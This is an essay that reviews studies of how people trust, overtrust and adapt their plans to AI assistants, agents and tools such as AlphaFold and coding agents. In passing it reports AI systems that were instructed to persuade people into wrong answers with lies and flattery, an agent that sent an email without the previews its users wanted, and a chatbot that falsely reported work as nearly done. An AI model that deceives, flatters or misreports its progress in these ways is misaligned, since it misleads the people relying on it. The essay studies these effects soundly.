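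Some of that extra trust was deserved, because advice that fits a person's priorities is better for that person. The trust ratings covered the recommendations as a whole, so they can't show whether participants also thought the program was better at finding gunmen. The gap between how well participants felt they had done and their actual performance hints that they did think so, but an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real improvement in performance. A later simulation study, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), found that mismatched values reduced trust in a robot only when the risks were high.

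Knowing who somebody is seems to have less effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the United Kingdom consider a budget that experts recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For about half the participants, it explained itself in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. This tailoring did not detectably change their trust or their decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. People who thought the assistant competent were more likely to follow it, but they rated its competence only after deciding, so the decision may have influenced the rating. The study does not show whether knowing people's aims would matter more, because an assistant can know that somebody is a nurse without knowing what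 she wants from a flood budget.

An assistant can also show understanding by noticing when a person is stuck. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while a program monitored their skin conductance and mouse movements and offered explanations from a language model. Accuracy was 62% when the help was timed to signs of difficulty, 51% when it was deliberately mistimed and 55% when it was timed at random. Participants also rated the program as more benevolent when its help was well timed. It was no more loyal to them than when its help was mistimed, so responding to their difficulty had changed how they judged its goodwill.

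Advisers can also appeal to people by reasoning from what they care about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For a parent who puts family first and has been offered a promotion, the replies would run like this:

- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
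- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children.

About 40% of the time, participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the decision they favoured. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative they had not considered, based on values they hold. Seeking one would be sensible, but a disloyal adviser could use a person's own values to argue them into a choice somebody else wants. The study measured whom people would ask rather than whose advice they would take, and it inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire.

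Participants had preferred the adviser that gave good reasons, but they had no clear favourite when they picked advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, in 27% when it would draft a message, and in 38% when it would act for them.

These experiments make it likely that people trust an assistant more overall when it fits their aims and needs, and that some of this trust is in its loyalty. It is reasonable to suspect that people also overrate its skill, but none of the experiments tested this cleanly. A clean test would give two groups equally skilled assistants, only one of which understood people's aims, and ask both groups how skilled their assistant was.

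### Following wrong answers

The evidence that people follow wrong advice is much stronger. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had answered.

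In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer, as did 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong all four times. The researchers chose a last question that each participant was unsure about and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a false answer, it still persuaded participants 96% of the time.

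Feedback mattered most. Across the four experiments, people who received it went along with a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the assistant's record had made no difference. Outside a laboratory, people mostly ask about things they don't already know, and they may not learn for months, if ever, whether the advice was good.

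The first experiment also shows how hard it is to tell whether an assistant is making mistakes or deliberately misleading its user. Students with the always-wrong assistant noticed that it was often wrong, rating how often at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. But when the researchers asked them why, they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate misdirection (5.9) almost equally likely. The difference matters because an assistant that makes honest mistakes may still be safe to use on easier tasks, while one that someone has set up to mislead its user is not.

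These experiments tested a harsh case, in which the researchers instructed the model to persuade, allowed it to lie, and told participants not to look anything up. However, they compared the models with human advisers on equal terms, and in the fourth experiment people went along with language models 83% of the time and with other people 65%.

Wrong advice can also stop people from noticing that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. The second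 study, with 812 people, also measured accuracy and confidence. It paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one.

| Measure | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

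Payment made people ask for advice slightly less often and improved their accuracy, but their confidence stayed about twice as high as without AI. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically in a later study, the share of declined answers again fell, from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately used questions of a kind the assistant could not answer, because they wanted to isolate deference rather than measure how accurate assistants are. Newer models got many of the questions right. Somebody who believes that an assistant is right three times out of four would also be consistent in reporting 75% confidence in its answer. Their mistake was to assume that the assistant was as reliable on these questions as on others.

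Several features of assistants encourage overtrust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which reviews research on human oversight, reports that users take fluent prose and citations as signs of accuracy, and that they trust flattering models more than less flattering ones. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in the conversations they studied. An assistant that approvingly repeats a person's goals would have this persuasive advantage even if no one intended it.

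### Handing over the work

People who use software agents have more work to check, but often less reason to check it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of coding agents, several participants checked later tasks more carefully after noticing a failure, but the effect seemed short-lived. They checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. Making an agent's work easier to inspect doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing what an agent had done on a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

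Users can also find that they have given an agent more authority than they meant to. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one, it drafted and sent an email to a professor from a test account. Students rated the task's success at 3.7 out of 5 but their trust at only 3.1, the lowest for any task. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without a preview. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

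Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. They argue that actions that other people could see and nobody could undo triggered it, rather than high stakes. Students trusted the agent about as much to check whether an assignment was ready to hand in as they did with a timetable, even though the researchers had classed the assignment check as the riskiest task.

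The students had trusted the agent to understand a limit they never stated, and some may not have known they had that limit until the agent crossed it. Their complaint was about this rather than the agent's ability. But the study is small, and the researchers inferred regret from written comments rather than measuring it. The researchers' instructions also told students to have the email sent, so the agent followed its orders even though it went further than the students wanted. The study is therefore a good example of misplaced trust in an assistant's understanding of a goal, but a weaker example of an agent acting without authority.

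People may also rely on help that hasn't come. After Liu and colleagues' experiment with well-timed explanations, some participants said they had waited for the program to step in. "I kept waiting for it," said one, about a block of questions in which the help often failed to appear. Another felt relaxed in the later questions because help would come anyway. Of those who expressed a preference, 22 wanted the program to take the initiative and three wanted more control. Liu and colleagues suspect a loop in which timely help raises trust, and trust makes people readier to rely on the next offer. Their only evidence was interview remarks from a short laboratory session, and they did not measure how much effort people held back. Still, this kind of reliance grows as the assistant gets better at judging when its user needs help, and counting accepted suggestions would not detect it.

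### Aims that grow too large

If people overrate what an assistant can do, they may also overrate what they can do with it, and set goals they can't reach even with help. Suppose Joan is choosing between writing a history of her street and a history of the whole town in its own dialect. She values the street history at 10 and the town history at 30. With the assistant's help, her real chance of finishing is 80% for the street and 10% for the town, so the street is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the town 0.1 × 30 = 3. If she thinks the assistant raises her chance with the town to 50%, the town looks worth 15 and she picks it. Her choice lowers her expected value from 8 to 3, and she may spend a year on a history she is unlikely to finish.

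Someone who compares many projects and picks the one that looks best will tend to pick one whose prospects she has overrated, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. The problem gets worse as she considers more projects, and an assistant that makes every project look feasible gives her more projects that she might overrate.

Overtrust has the opposite effect to the drift described earlier. Joan moved towards newspapers because she judged the assistant accurately. If she had believed it was good at dialect, she might have kept to her interviews longer, or planned far too many of them.

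*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it lists a "reinforcing loop of unobtainable goals" among the ways to lose control. On that definition, inflated aims could make a person lose control of a project even if the assistant obeyed every instruction. The coding study suggests one way such a loop could start. It warns that agents can let less experienced programmers produce work they cannot evaluate, and those programmers would then have no good way to tell that a larger project was beyond them. The loop could also start if access to an assistant stops people from admitting that they don't know something, as the film experiments suggest, because it might also stop them from admitting that a task is beyond them.

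This is still an argument rather than a finding, because the experiments measured answers, actions and ratings, not the goals that people set themselves or whether they reached them. An ambitious project can also be worthwhile if it is never finished, since half a history of the town may be worth more than a complete history of one street. And assistants do make some goals achievable, so a person who aims higher after getting one may be right to do so. Researchers could test the argument by asking people to choose projects before and after some weeks with an assistant and to estimate their chances of finishing them, then counting later what they had finished. They would need to wait because a project such as a book may take a year to fail. That delay also makes it hard for people to correct their own aims, whereas they can correct a wrong answer about a film in a minute.

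### Is "overtrust" the wrong word?

Some people use their assistant every day even though they know it is unreliable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded video diaries, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours.

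The users most often said that AI had made them more capable. Lotte, a flight attendant, became a DJ with its help. Rhonda, a small business owner, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited it with much larger changes in her life, including her escape from a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure. This didn't bother him, and he said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

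Beacock and colleagues reject the term "overtrust" for this behavior. They argue that these users weigh what the machine does for them against the problems its mistakes cause, rather than asking whether it deserves trust. The older theory, in which reliable performance builds trust and failure destroys it, doesn't fit people who start out enthusiastic and remain so despite failures.

Continuing to use an unreliable tool does not prove overtrust. A person can expect errors, catch most of them and still benefit from using it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also reports a gap between trust and use. Students described AI as terrible at maths but relied on it anyway because it was available at two in the morning. Correcting their opinion of its accuracy would not have changed their reliance on it much.

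But the ethnography doesn't rule out overtrust. Sal noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange, so he had relied on it even though he didn't trust its source. Lila showed overtrust in the ordinary sense. She revised her work emails endlessly with a chatbot, and said it led her to believe that whatever it produced was much better than what she could do. The others are judging themselves rather than the machine, and people can be wrong about themselves too. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may bring confidence without new skills or material benefits. If so, these users have overrated what they and the assistant can do together, which is the error that leads people to aim too high.

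The sample also favours the researchers' conclusion, because they recruited people who used a chatbot every day and were unlikely to include anyone who had given up after a bad failure. Google, which makes one of the chatbots that participants used, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. These limitations don't make the interviews untrue, and many participants spoke freely about their fears of dependence and of "getting dumb". But the study is weaker evidence of how often it is wise to keep using a chatbot than of why people do so.

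### The cost of too little trust

People also make mistakes by trusting an assistant too little, and in some experiments these outnumber the mistakes they make by trusting it too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the system in 30.5% of all trials: 20.8% in which its advice was correct and 9.7% in which it was wrong. They followed wrong advice in another 15.3%. They made the right decision about whether to follow the system in about 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed it.

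This doesn't make blind trust a good policy, because its results depend on how often the advice is right and how much harm each kind of error does. With advice that was right only 40% of the time, blind trust would have been wrong in most trials. But the experiment does show that lowering people's trust across the board would have made these participants worse off. They needed to tell good advice from bad, which remedies for overtrust must also help people do. The different ways of presenting the advice changed how often participants followed it, but none made them better at telling good advice from bad.

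Reluctance to accept help also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on surveys in which often fewer than 10% of people used optional explanations, and many had already misread the question by the time help reached them. In Park and colleagues' study, some people protected their control by refusing to let any adviser act for them, but in everyday life they would also have to do all the work themselves.

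Too little trust can lead people to aim too low, just as too much can lead them to aim too high. If Joan remembers the assistant's first bad transcript and never tries an improved version of the assistant, she may keep avoiding the tapes long after it can transcribe them well.

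## Do people change their plans to suit the assistant?

Joan is an invented example, and a drift like hers would be hard to detect in a real person. But researchers have looked for adaptation to machines in how people operate a device, the details of a task, the projects people take on, and the direction of whole scientific fields. The evidence is strongest for how people operate devices. There, they change how they pursue a goal but mostly keep the goal. Studies of projects and fields come closer to what happened to Joan, but causes are much harder to establish in them because they rely on records of what people did.

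### How people operate the system

In shared control, a person and an assistive program steer the same device at the same time. The program infers where the person is heading from how they move the controls. Designers usually assume that people move the controls the same way with or without help.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this assumption with a computer game. They had 24 people, most of them students, use the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in under a second, so it was hard to control unaided. Its movement combined two commands:

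movement = γ × (person's command) + (1 − γ) × (program's command)

Each participant played for a minute with γ at 1, which gave them full control, a minute at 0.5, and a minute at 0. At 0, the program moved the ball by itself and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the person wanted.

The more the program contributed, the more bubbles people popped and the less they changed direction. With full control, 16 people mentioned specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals. When they shared control equally, many said they steered towards a group of bubbles and left the precise aiming to the program. One "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". When the program did all the steering, ten said they pressed keys more or less at random.

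Random key presses can mislead goal inference, because the program still treats them as evidence of what the person wants. They did no harm in the game, where every bubble was worth the same, but they could if a robot arm had to identify which of several cups someone was reaching for.

Everyone in the game was trying to pop bubbles, so the study shows only that people adapted how they played, not what they were trying to do. The same is true of Aronson and Short's other experiment, in which 30 people in a public walkway steered a robot arm towards a cup of sweets while the program pulled it towards the wrong places. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. They improved slightly with practice, and some found positions where the arm stayed nearly still without their help. People can evidently stick to a goal despite misguided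 assistance when they can see it and see the arm missing it. Joan had no such warning, because she had asked for every newspaper report she received.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) went further and built a robot meant to change people's choices. Their 51 participants used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. After some practice, each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first, and the researchers set the robot to favor the other one. This stood in for situations in which the robot has better information, for instance that one bottle is too heavy for it.

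The robot had to decide when to keep heading toward its own goal. To do this, it estimated each person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see it heading there. If the robot moved right, it lowered its estimate of α when the person kept pushing left and raised it when the person followed.

The robot received a reward of 11 for reaching its own bottle and 10 for reaching the person's. It lost up to 0.32 for each step on which it appeared to pursue a different goal from the person's. Three such steps could therefore remove 0.96 of the 1-point advantage of reaching its own bottle, so the robot soon switched to the person's bottle when the person persisted.

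Of the 16 people who used this robot, 12 guided it to the bottle it preferred on at least one of three attempts, and nine did so on the last attempt. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles. People trusted the robot that led them about as much as the one that followed them (the difference was not significant), and more than a version that ignored their choice.

This goes slightly beyond operation, because people changed their immediate goal, although they were still clearing the table. But they had little reason to care which bottle went first, since the bottles stood symmetrically and the robot's choice was better only in its reward settings. People may readily give up a weak preference when a machine favors another option, even if they gain nothing they can see. This result does not show whether they would give up something they cared about.

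### The details of a task

When someone asks a chatbot for a travel plan or an essay, they leave many details open, and either they or the model must settle them. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built a program called CoTrace to work out who settles what. It treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of checkable requirements. For a one-day plan for Manhattan, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch.

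CoTrace uses language models to analyse the record of a conversation in four steps.

1. It divides the messages into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
2. It lists the requirements and notes who created, revised or deleted each of them.
3. It judges whether earlier actions influenced each requirement directly, implicitly or not at all, and gives each action an influence score.
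4. It adds up the scores for each speaker in each role.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker p to requirement r in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers every action a that p took in that role, and I(a → r) is the influence of that action on the requirement.

Suppose Joan asks for an outline of her chapter on the fire. The assistant arranges it by date, and she replies that each date should have its own section. CoTrace would list Joan as the creator of that requirement but also count the assistant's influence, since she was responding to its outline. This seems to be the usual pattern. Kim and colleagues examined a small sample of requirements that users had created under a model's influence and found that 60% were responses to something the model had produced, such as a draft.

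The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and nearly all of the execution. They rarely shaped the overall outcome, but contributed more to the smaller goals within it, and more still to specific requirements. In data analysis, they eventually created more requirements than the users did. Many of the models' requirements concerned technical limits or checks for correctness, which users seldom specified.

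Kim and colleagues also compared the chatbots with software agents in another collection of real interactions and found that the agents created a much smaller share of the requirements.

| Task | Requirements created by chatbots | Requirements created by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

This is surprising, because agents act more independently. Part of the explanation seems to be that they write less to users. In simulations where language models also played the users, assistants that had to send a message before using any tool contributed directly to 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for those that could use tools without sending one. An assistant that describes its plan has more opportunities to propose something. The agents in the simulations mostly sent messages to report what they had already done.

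The low figures for agents don't necessarily mean that their users had more control. CoTrace tracks explicit goals, but an agent may settle a detail, such as which source to use, without stating a requirement. The two collections also came from different users and models, so the table does not isolate the effect of using an agent.

In the simulations, the assistants' share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated users gave only vague directions. But the number of requirements barely correlated with the quality of the result, so letting the assistant fill in more details did not obviously improve the work.

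Kim and colleagues studied whether people notice this influence by having ten people plan one trip with a language model and another with a human partner. Participants rated their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5, then rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points. One participant agreed with the results but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

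The 1.8-point change concerns who did the work, not who decided what the work should be. On average, participants' ratings of how much they shaped the goals themselves rose by only 0.2 points, and their ratings of how much the model did fell by only 0.4. Individual ratings changed more, by an average of 1.0 and 1.6 points respectively, but the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. This suggests that people are unsure how much a model shapes their goals, but not that they consistently underestimate it. The researchers acknowledge that the scores shown on the screen may also have influenced participants' ratings.

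CoTrace gives good evidence that models help determine the details of a task, but much weaker evidence that people change their plans, because a conversation log starts with the first request. When a model adds a rest stop to an itinerary, the person may have wanted one all along, had no view, or meant to walk all afternoon. In Joan's case, CoTrace might find that each set of newspaper reports influenced her next question, but it would not show that she never arranged the interview.

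### The choice of project

Programmers are useful to study because many use AI assistants and their choices leave public records. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, has argued that programmers are already choosing languages to suit their assistants. Its main evidence is that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most-used language on the site. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) reports that TypeScript grew 66% over the year.

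TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what type of value each variable holds, such as text or a number. In *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths, who works with developers on GitHub's behalf, argues that these declarations help a model write reliable code. Developers notice that the work goes smoothly and choose the language again, which Griffiths calls a "convenience loop". More use also produces more code for training models, which could make them better at the language.

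GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* adds that developers who use AI tools are more likely to choose typed languages for new projects. That fits the argument, but developers who choose typed languages might be more interested in AI tools for some other reason. TypeScript's rise could also have other causes, such as popular frameworks that use it by default.

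A ranking of languages also can't show that anyone changed their mind. According to Griffiths, 80% of new developers on GitHub use Copilot, the company's AI assistant, within their first week. Many of the people behind TypeScript's growth may therefore be newcomers who never preferred another language. GitHub also has a commercial interest in the idea that AI is changing how developers work. The ranking is more than a year old, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record activity as developers build with agents. Agents may affect their choice of language differently.

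Griffiths also gives an example of the opposite effect. Many programmers dislike writing shell scripts, short programs that run a computer's commands in sequence, and used to avoid them. She argues that AI has removed much of the difficulty, so programmers now use shell scripts where they are the right tool. The assistant made their choices depend less on convenience and more on what the task required.

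Programmers have a plausible reason to adapt, since assistants handle some tools better than others. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested six language models on 170 libraries (collections of ready-made code). How well the models used a library varied substantially, even among libraries with similar functions and popularity. The researchers urge developers to consider these differences when choosing libraries, so they recommend adapting to the assistant as good practice.

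*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that LLMs systematically favour certain libraries and languages, and warns that this could entrench the ones already common in their training data. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) develops a similar "rich get richer" hypothesis. If a programmer lets an agent choose the library, the agent's choice can shape the project without changing the programmer's preferences. These papers explain how developers could adapt their plans to the assistant, but they don't show that developers have done so.

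Other evidence suggests that assistants broaden what programmers take on. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub over 28 months. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the first code change that listed Claude as a co-author. They compared developers who had started using it with those who would start later.

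In the month they adopted the assistant, developers used 2.5 more programming languages than before, when they averaged 0.9 a month. That average was below one because it included months with no recorded programming work. The number of languages they used for the first time rose by 1.2, about four times the usual rate. Developers who had worked in only a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range.

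Some of this increase could be the agent's own output, but about two-thirds of the rise in the number of languages remained when Quispe and Xu excluded everything Claude had co-authored. They also note that they measured the languages in which people produced working code, not the languages those people could write unaided.

However, people may have chosen the new project before they adopted the assistant. Someone who decides to write a program in Rust without knowing the language has a good reason to install Claude Code that week. The data would then show a new language and a new assistant together, even though the assistant had not changed the plan. Quispe and Xu acknowledge that none of their checks rule this out, and call their results associations rather than settled causal effects.

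*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found similar evidence by comparing the same developers at times when they used AI more and less. The libraries they used suggested that AI helped them move into new areas of programming.

GitHub's ranking and Quispe and Xu's results could both be right, because each programmer's choices can widen while those of programmers as a group narrow. Suppose one person works only in Rust, another only in Ruby and a third only in Swift. They all get an assistant that is best at Python and TypeScript, and they add both. Each now uses three languages instead of one, but if they divide their time equally among them, two-thirds of the group's work is in Python and TypeScript.

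All these studies concern which project people choose or which tools they use for it. Someone who writes a recipe app in TypeScript instead of JavaScript still makes a recipe app, but someone who takes on a project because an agent can handle an unfamiliar language has adapted their aims, even if they are glad of it. Records of which programming languages people use rarely show which of these changes has happened.

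### The direction of a field

AI use in science shows a similar contrast between individual and collective effects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

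To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They measured the "diameter" of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

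The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. It is easy to misread as a drop over time in the range of topics science covers, because the study's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range by that amount, and a summary from the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, repeats the claim. AI papers could be more tightly clustered than others while science as a whole covered as wide a range of topics as before, or a wider one if the AI papers clustered around new topics.

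Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor in where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funders' priorities had almost no relation to it. Joan's situation is similar, because there are large digital archives of newspapers but not of her neighbours' dialect. But some scientists may have used AI because they already worked on subjects with plenty of data, rather than moving to those subjects because of AI. The comparison doesn't show whether any of them would have studied something else without AI, and the researchers say they cannot fully establish cause.

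AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, provides a better opportunity to study cause and effect. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared how research on two groups of proteins changed between 2017 and 2024. About 8% of the proteins in their database already had a shape from experiments, so AI predictions of protein shapes told biologists little new about them. For the rest, the predictions were a large and unexpected gain. The comparison left out papers that reported new shapes.

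Before the release, the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards, basic research on the proteins with no earlier structure rose by 16–25% relative to the others, depending on how the researchers counted papers. This relative rise reached 35–40% by 2024. A relative rise of 22% would mean 22% more papers if research on the other group had held steady, but only about 10% more if it had fallen by 10%. By 2024, papers on proteins without an earlier structure were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it more plausible that AlphaFold caused the shift.

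Biologists who determine protein shapes by experiment, however, kept doing so at about the same rate. Overall, they hardly shifted away from the proteins AlphaFold could easily predict. Hill and Stein note that experiments can still reveal things the predictions miss, and that scientists may also prefer to continue work they have spent years learning to do. The study also found no detectable rise in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, although that estimate was imprecise.

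Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, studied 245,396 experimental structures and also found a shift towards unfamiliar proteins. The share of novel proteins among them had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were confident, so biologists had moved towards work that the tool did well. This led them to unfamiliar proteins because AlphaFold did well on many of them.

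Sun and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let z be the distance of a project from existing knowledge, and let h(z) be a researcher's estimate of the chance that it will succeed. The benefit of a tool is the ratio of that chance with the tool to the chance without it:

r(z) = h_with(z) / h_without(z)

If r falls as z rises, the tool helps most with familiar subjects and draws people towards them. If r rises with z, the tool draws them towards unfamiliar ones.

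Suppose a biologist can study a familiar protein, with a 60% chance of success and a value of 10 if the study succeeds, or an unfamiliar one, with a 10% chance and a value of 25. If the two studies need the same resources, the familiar protein is the better choice, with an expected value of 6 against 2.5. The table shows how two tools would affect the choice.

| Tool | Chance with the familiar protein | Chance with the unfamiliar protein | Expected values | Better choice |
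|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 6 and 2.5 | Familiar |
| Helps most with familiar work | 90% | 11% | 9 and 2.75 | Familiar, by a wider margin |
| Helps most with unfamiliar work | 66% | 30% | 6.6 and 7.5 | Unfamiliar |

The model helps reconcile the AlphaFold results with those of Hao and colleagues. Most of the AI methods Hao and colleagues studied probably helped most where data were plentiful, while AlphaFold added most where biologists had little information. Joan's assistant was like the tool that helps most with familiar work, because it helped most with newspapers, which were already her easier source.

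All three studies of science are observational, since none assigned AI tools to scientists at random. AlphaFold's sudden release makes cause and effect easier to judge, but the comparison still isn't an experiment. These tools also don't infer goals. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without estimating why a biologist wants it, and most of the methods in the larger study are techniques for analysing data. The studies support the idea that a tool's strengths can redirect research, but we can't tell from them whether the effect would be stronger with an assistant that also guesses what people want and offers them more of it.

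### Aims before and after

Researchers can't tell whether an assistant has changed someone's aims unless they know what the aims were beforehand. Of these studies, only the one by Nikolaidis and colleagues recorded a choice before the machine tried to influence it and then checked whether people kept to it. That choice was between two bottles, and people had made it only minutes earlier and had little reason to care about it. Aronson and Short set the aim themselves. Kim and colleagues had records of conversations, Quispe and Xu had records of code, and the studies of science had published papers, none of which list what people had meant to do and then dropped.

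To study drift like Joan's, researchers would ask people about their projects, including which parts they cared about most, before giving them assistants with different strengths. If a hundred people were planning local histories, half could get an assistant that was good with newspapers and half one that was good with recorded speech. Some people in both groups would change their plans anyway, as people do when they start work on a book. But if the plans in each group moved towards whatever its assistant did well, the assistant would be the likely cause. The researchers would also need to ask people why their plans had changed, since a person can discover a better subject in the archives as well as drift into a more convenient one.

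Asking people about their aims at the start could affect the result. Someone who has just written that the interviews matter most may hold on to them longer than someone who wasn't asked, so the study could underestimate how much people drift from their aims in everyday use.

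## When is it reasonable to fit one's plans to a tool?

Most changes of plan that follow a new tool are sensible, because the effort something takes affects whether it is worth doing. Someone who buys a bicycle starts visiting friends she used to find too far away. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) points out that fast transport has changed what people count as near, so that London can seem closer to a Parisian than French towns at the same distance. A Parisian who spends her weekends in London has fitted her aims to the railway, but it would be odd to tell her she has lost anything by it.

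People also adapt to their own limits, usually to their benefit. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, mentions children who want to fly like birds and her own childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such wishes and are better off. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, observes that in one sense all preferences are adaptive, since they reflect the options people can reasonably expect and what they think they can do. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as irrational adaptations are fully rational and worth pursuing.

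It can be reasonable to change one's plans to suit an assistant, as Joan did. But she switched to a book she cared about less, and that was sensible only if the effort she saved was worth more than what she gave up.

### When the cheaper book is the better choice

Suppose Joan can measure the worth of each book and the effort it takes on a single scale. A book of interviews is worth 10 units to her and takes 6 units of effort. A newspaper history is worth 8 and takes 5. Working alone, she is sure to finish either, so the book of interviews is the better choice, with a net worth of 4 compared with 3.

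The assistant cuts the effort to 5 for the interviews and to 1 for the newspapers. In the original story, the assistant was as good with newspapers as she thought. Suppose instead that it sometimes misses or misreads so much that the newspaper history is worthless, and that she has spent the effort either way. If p is the chance that it succeeds, the newspaper history scores 8p − 1 on average. The interviews still score 10 − 5 = 5, because their success depends on her.

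| Chance that the assistant succeeds with newspapers | Newspaper history | Interviews | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.6 | 5 | Newspapers |
| 80% | 5.4 | 5 | Newspapers |
| 75% | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| 60% | 3.8 | 5 | Interviews |

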